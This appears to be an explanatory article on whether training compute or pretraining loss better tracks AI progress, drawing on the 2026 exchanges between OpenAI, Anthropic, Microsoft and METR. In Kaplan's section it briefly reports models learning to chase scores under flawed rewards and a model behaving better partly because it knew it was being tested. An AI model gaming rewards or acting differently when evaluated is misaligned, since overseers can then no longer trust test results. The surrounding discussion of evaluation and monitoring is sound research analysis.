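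Nesov had separately estimated about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for the largest models of 2026, probably including Mythos 5. He points out that "most" is consistent with that estimate, because the Mythos and Fable models and probably Opus 5.5 could all be exceptions. But he seems to have become less confident in the estimate, since his reply works through what would follow if Fable 5 had been trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

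The statement does not cover Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 for Claude Opus 4, because that model came out in 2025. The estimate looks a little less likely now, but Epoch AI had already called it speculative and given a range that went down to 5 × 10^25.

The projection of about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 also still holds, because it covers every company and a handful of smaller Claude runs makes little difference. If anything, the statement is evidence for the conservative scenario of about 10. Epoch AI calculated the largest run of each year from investment in chips, the computing power that a dollar buys, and the length of a run, then assumed that the training compute of other models would be distributed below it much as in the past. A company that buys many more chips but keeps most of its runs small does not fit that pattern. If several others did the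 same, the projected count would be too high.

The statement can't lower a trend line that includes only the models trained with the most compute, either, because that sample leaves out a very capable model trained with relatively little compute. The compute used in the largest runs could keep growing fivefold a year while many of the best models used far less, and both Epoch AI and Anthropic would be right.

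### How far McCandlish's conclusion goes

According to IT之家, McCandlish argued from the figures that compute tracks progress at the frontier less closely than people expect, because much of the recent gain came from better algorithms. He expects that progress could accelerate without much larger training runs as AI systems take over more algorithm research. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports Kaplan's stronger claim that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10^26 FLOP, even if it put no limit on the speed of its own research.

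The commenter backslashN called this bad news for proposals to slow AI through international monitoring of large computing clusters. One such proposal, Plan A, would let researchers publish better algorithms because only monitored clusters could make full use of them. Another commenter inferred that secret projects would be easier than Plan A's designers had assumed, and that a pause therefore could not last as long.

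Nesov thought the effect would depend on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. Suppose Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and the methods developed since then are three times as efficient. Matching Fable 5 would still take 10^26 FLOP, which is too much for anyone with a small cluster, and matching the later Fable 5.2 would take more.

McCandlish's conclusion also rests on unnamed models from one company, and the public can't separate the effect of algorithms from that of better data or larger teacher models. Anthropic has a stake in how people read the figures, because it has argued since June for lowering the legal threshold to 10^25 FLOP. McCandlish acknowledged that a lower threshold could affect Anthropic more than most developers, because he believes its training is more efficient, though he can't see other companies' numbers. That makes the policy argument look less self-serving,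 but it also means Anthropic's runs may be a poor guide to those of other developers.

Finding better algorithms also takes compute. Kaplan still describes compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need it. This fits Denain and Wu's finding that final runs account for a minority of research spending. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an analysis in which Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year, close to the trend line's rate, even though most of the company's released models stayed under 10^26.

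Anthropic is also still planning larger runs. It has delayed pretraining its next frontier model until January 2027, and Nesov guesses this run will use about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, at least 15 times as much as most Claude models released in 2026.

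## Does pretraining loss show progress better than compute?

Pretraining loss shows progress in the quality of a base model better than compute does. Loss falls when a developer uses more compute, and also when it finds a better method or better data, while a compute total measures only the compute used. But loss reflects almost nothing that happens after pretraining, and a published value depends on the test text and on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens.

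### What OpenAI's chief scientist proposed

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the first curve on 22 November 2026 in an essay called *Perplexity and Intelligence*. It shows the log-perplexity, or loss, of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5. Log-perplexity is the average loss per token over a test text. The loss on each token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. For example, the loss is 0.69 when p is 50% and 2.30 when p is 10%.

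The table converts the values back into probabilities, assuming the usual natural logarithms. The third and fourth values come from Anthropic's reply to Pachocki, as reported by IT之家, and the next two from 机器之心.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o and o1 | about 0.904 | 40% |
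| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 47% |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% |
| Range where Pachocki expects new abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% |

In Pachocki's view, pretraining creates a model's abilities, and prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning mostly draw them out. If he is right, pretraining loss measures progress at the stage where abilities form. Loss also stays usable for longer than a benchmark. GPT-4 nearly maxed out the tests people used for GPT-2 and GPT-3, and those earlier models would fail most of today's tests. Developers can also measure loss before reinforcement learning begins, which gives them some warning of what the finished model may do.

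Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based on loss and other measurements. They would not go past a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as developing a successor to reading a model's written reasoning.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) gives the idea some support. It found that models with the same loss performed about equally well on other tasks, even when they differed in size and amount of training data, provided that they shared the same text corpus, tokenizer and model design. Models within a research project can meet those conditions, but models from two different companies rarely do.

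Pachocki's own evidence is less controlled. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year, and the groundbreaking results began with a model whose loss was about 0.76. Zvi Mowshowitz doesn't doubt this account but points out that everything about the models was improving at once, so the timing doesn't show that the lower loss caused the jump. Pachocki acknowledges that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which loss, and he doesn't know what to expect at 0.68.

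### What the axes do and don't show

The chart is much better labelled than xAI's slide for Grok 4. Its vertical axis has numbers and a named quantity, and its horizontal axis gives dates, but it doesn't show compute. For GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI plotted loss on its internal code against relative compute, without dates. Readers can't simply overlay the two charts to recover the compute, because Pachocki describes this chart's test text as OpenAI's current main dataset, which may differ from the one used in 2023.

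The test text is a fixed snapshot of company code that OpenAI kept out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Pachocki chose it because OpenAI relies most on the loss measured on this text, but concedes that predicting code is a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what OpenAI trained them on. The same problem could affect newer models, because doubling the share of code in a model's training data should lower its loss on this test even if the model gets no better at anything else.

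Pachocki lists four limits of the measure:

- Developers use different test texts and training data, so their values are hard to compare.
- Loss doesn't correspond to any task that people care about.
- It leaves out advances made after pretraining, most notably reasoning at length before answering.
- Nobody knows the floor, the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor, because no text is completely predictable.

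Converting loss into compute depends on the floor, which has the same effect on this chart as an axis that starts at an unknown value. The formula OpenAI fitted for GPT-4 has a constant c for the floor, and only the loss above c shrinks as compute grows. With the Chinchilla constants given earlier, the loss above c is proportional to compute to the power −0.154. The next table uses that rate to estimate how much more compute GPT-4's methods would have needed to reduce the loss from 0.91 to GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761.

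| Assumed floor | Loss above the floor, GPT-4 | Loss above the floor, GPT-6.2 Astra | Extra compute with the old methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.761 | 3 times |
| 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.261 | 19 times |
| 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.111 | 256 times |

The exponent comes from ordinary text rather than code, so these multiples are only illustrative. But they show why converting a fall of 0.149 into effective compute requires knowing the floor. They also explain Pachocki's remark that progress will seem to slow near the floor while each small gain represents a larger improvement in the model.

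### Loss per token and bits per byte

Loss per token depends on how long the tokens are. If two models predict a 44,000-byte file equally well, but one's tokenizer averages 4.0 bytes per token and the other's averages 4.4, the second model's loss per token is 10% higher because the same total loss is divided among 10,000 tokens instead of 11,000.

| Tokenizer | Tokens in the file | Loss per token | Total loss | Loss per byte |
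|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 bytes per token | 11,000 | 0.90 nats | 9,900 nats | 0.225 nats |
| 4.4 bytes per token | 10,000 | 0.99 nats | 9,900 nats | 0.225 nats |

If two models give a file the same probability, their total loss on it is the same. But if the second model splits the file into fewer tokens, its loss per token is higher. The first model might score 0.90 nats per token and the second 0.99 (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). On OpenAI's chart, that difference would look like the progress from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

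Bits per byte removes the problem by dividing by the length of the text itself:

bits per byte = loss per token in nats ÷ (bytes per token × ln 2)

Both models come to 0.325 bits per byte. The conversion takes only one extra number, the average bytes per token on the test text, which a company can publish without revealing anything about the model's size or training. The conversion doesn't make results on different test texts comparable, because repetitive code is easier to predict than a novel, whatever the unit.

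Mowshowitz reports a concern that the values on OpenAI's curve don't correct for a change of tokenizer, from cl100k in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to o200k in GPT-4o. If each o200k token covered 5% more bytes of OpenAI's code, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would equal 0.861 on the older scale, and the improvement since GPT-4 would be about 0.05 instead of almost nothing. Part of the long flat stretch on the chart would then come from the change of tokenizer. The switch can't explain the steep fall in 2026, unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

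Mowshowitz also reports that Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, since OpenAI has said that the amount of held-out data is small. Every model predicts the same files, so a hard file raises the loss for all of them, which reduces the noise that a small sample adds to the comparison. A bias that grows with time would be more serious. For example, if newer training data contains more code that resembles OpenAI's, later models would do better on the snapshot for that reason alone. Results on a second text, such as ordinary prose, would help settle whether the curve's shape is an artifact.

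### Microsoft's comparable figure

Microsoft reported the first value from another company that readers can compare directly with OpenAI's, because it used OpenAI's test text, with permission, and the two companies use the same tokenizer. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, gave a log-perplexity of 0.819 for MAI-2 Base in a post that Mowshowitz quotes. Suleyman put the model in the same range as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. He called the access to OpenAI's data a special case and expects other companies to need bits per byte and different test texts.

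The 14.6 million GPU-hours that Microsoft used for pretraining seem to be for MAI-2 Base. At 30 to 50% utilisation of the BF16 peak, that is 3.9 to 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, so loss can be compared with compute for a few models. Epoch AI estimated the compute totals for the two OpenAI models.

| Model | Pretraining compute | Log-perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP | about 0.91 |
| GPT-4.5 (2025) | 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP | 0.876 |
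| MAI-2 Base (2026) | 3.9 to 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP | 0.819 |

By compute alone, MAI-2 Base is no advance on GPT-4.5, but its loss is 0.057 lower, a larger drop than from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. Better methods, better data or a training mix with more code must account for most of the difference. The main uncertainty about GPT-4.5's compute doesn't weaken this conclusion, because the true total is more likely to be above the estimate than below it. If Microsoft trained in FP8, MAI-2 Base could have used up to about 10^26 FLOP, and the extra compute would explain somewhat more of the difference in loss.

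### Equal loss, unequal ability

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December with his company's curve. According to 机器之心, Kaplan agrees that total training compute is now a much worse measure of a model's ability than loss. But he argues that loss is a poor basis for a limit, mainly because it doesn't account for reinforcement learning.

Kaplan compared each model's loss with its score on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's capability index.

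| Model | Pretraining loss, on its developer's own scale | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Claude's score rose by more than 10 points and the score of OpenAI's models rose by 22, with almost no change in pretraining loss. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower, so a limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5, the weaker model, first.

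In a similar case among Anthropic's newer models, an internal model from August 2026 has a loss of 0.238 and scores 175.8, while Opus 5.5 has a higher loss, 0.243, but scores 177.4. Even when loss did fall, the score gain for a given drop varied. Loss fell by 0.002 from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 and the score rose 4.7 points, but from Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.2 loss fell three times as much and the score rose only 2 points.

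Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's warning that Anthropic and OpenAI each measure loss on their own data and in their own units, so readers can compare the shapes of the curves but not their heights. Claude's 0.279 and OpenAI's 0.904 therefore don't mean that Claude predicts text three times as well. The index scores may favor Claude, because Anthropic tested it in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public ones. This doesn't affect the comparison of o3 with GPT-4.5, since Anthropic tested both in the same way.

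Pachocki could accept all these numbers, since he had already listed advances outside pretraining among the limits. GPT-4.5 never had o3's reasoning training. With it, GPT-4.5 might well have overtaken o3, as the chess experiments described earlier would suggest. The table is therefore strong evidence against using loss to rank finished models or to decide which are safe to release, but only weak evidence against using it to measure what a base model could become.

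### How a developer could raise its loss on purpose

Companies usually want a low loss. Under a limit, a developer would want its reported loss to stay high while the finished model remained as good as ever. 机器之心 lists several ways Kaplan thinks it could do this:

- It could change how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining. The learning rate sets how far each step moves the parameters, and loss normally drops as developers reduce it, so a model measured before that reduction looks worse than it is.
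- It could train partly on another objective, or use a method such as text diffusion, which doesn't predict tokens one after another.
- It could let the format of the test text drift away from the format of the training data.

Some of these could happen without an intention to cheat, because a developer choosing between two equally good recipes would prefer the one with the higher loss. Kaplan argues that a developer gives up almost nothing by raising its loss, since customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss. To lower its score on a capability index, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results, and an auditor could catch the lie more easily.

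A limit on loss could also lead developers to use smaller base models with much more reinforcement learning, or to move next-token training into the reinforcement learning stage, where the limit wouldn't apply. Kaplan thinks this could be more dangerous, because a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores. He gives preliminary evidence from four models that went through post-training together. Scores for misaligned behaviour in automated tests fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, which has the weakest base, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, which has the strongest. But Fable 5.2 was also the most aware that it was being tested, which may partly explain its better behaviour. Results from four models at one company can't separate the effect of a stronger base from that of test awareness.

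Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with capability scores, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent evaluators working inside the companies would check the results.

### How much faster did OpenAI's loss fall in 2026?

The evaluator METR made the most widely cited calculation from OpenAI's chart. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two connected straight lines to the loss values, leaving out OpenAI's unreleased model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. 机器之心 reports that METR's estimate ranges from roughly 4 to 10 times.

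METR's multiple divides the rate of progress in 2026 by the slow rate before it, so a small change in the earlier rate changes the multiple a lot. Most of the early fall in loss came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, from 0.99 to 0.91. From GPT-4 to o3, loss fell only about 0.008 in 25 months, or 0.004 a year, and progress in 2026 was about 40 times as fast as that. However, if the tokenizer for GPT-4o and later models produced tokens 5% longer, correcting for it would roughly halve METR's multiple.

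OpenAI gives AI systems only a small part of the credit for the acceleration, though they have already helped design its newest models. In *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) criticises METR for leaving out what gw considers the default explanation, which is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then succeeded. Greg Brockman described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, once pretraining worked again, OpenAI could apply its accumulated ideas and use its much larger supply of chips in quick succession. If gw is right, the steep part of the curve is partly a catch-up, and extending it into 2027 would be a mistake.

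Anthropic's curve gives a rough check on this. The ratio of two slopes on the same curve has no unit, so readers can compare it between companies even when the curves' heights are meaningless. Anthropic's loss fell about 0.018 a year from Claude 1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then about 0.031 a year from there to the strongest internal model in November 2026, a little under twice as fast. The curve may bend more sharply than these averages show, since 机器之心 describes it as steepening in 2026. Still, Anthropic's change looks much smaller than OpenAI's, which fits gw's account that only OpenAI had a backlog to clear.

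### Why ability didn't speed up sevenfold

Neither Epoch AI's capability index nor MCI, a similar index from METR, shows a matching break in 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) described MCI four days before METR's analysis of the loss curve. On 5 December, three of its contributors suggested that the mismatch may arise because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note that was reviewed less than its usual reports.

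A model's score may rise with both the quality of its base model and how much it gains from writing out more reasoning. Through 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's base models barely improved, but reinforcement learning taught its models to use long reasoning well, and scores rose. In 2026 the base models improved quickly. If the gains from longer reasoning grew more slowly at the same time, their combined effect could have stayed close to its old trend.

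*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, finds that OpenAI's scores on the Epoch index began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, around the introduction of reasoning models. OpenAI's pretraining loss was nearly flat then. Anthropic's scores sped up by a similar amount about a year later. nostalgebraist asks why large-scale reinforcement learning, which reached Anthropic later, shouldn't explain this second change too, rather than AI systems speeding up research. A loss curve alone can't identify the cause, but it can show whether base models were improving at the time.

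There is also no reason to expect equal multiples. The forum post *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares loss to human reaction time, which is related to intelligence, but not linearly. It compares the index to IQ, where the size of a point depends on how the test's designers set the scale. A sevenfold change in loss or the index need not mean a sevenfold change in the other, or in anything a user would notice.

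### What still takes a compute figure

Before training starts, a developer can state the compute it plans to use but can only forecast the loss. Even if the forecast were as accurate as OpenAI's for GPT-4, a regulator would have to trust the curve the developer fitted to make it. Compute also leaves evidence outside the company, in chip purchases and electricity use. Checking a loss value requires access to the base model and the test text. If the text is public, later models may have trained on it, so the examiner would need new text for each round of testing.

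Loss can't show what a model cost, how many companies could afford to repeat the run, or what caused an improvement. A fall of 0.05 could come from five times the compute, a better dataset or a larger teacher model. Kaplan published Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP with a loss curve that kept falling. The curve made the statement more informative because readers could see that progress had continued under that limit.

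The largest gap is reinforcement learning compute. OpenAI's index scores rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3 while loss fell by 0.002, but without a figure for reinforcement learning compute, readers can't tell how much of that rise came from larger runs. A company could fill most of these gaps by publishing each model's loss in bits per byte on a named text, along with its pretraining and reinforcement learning compute, each in FLOP.
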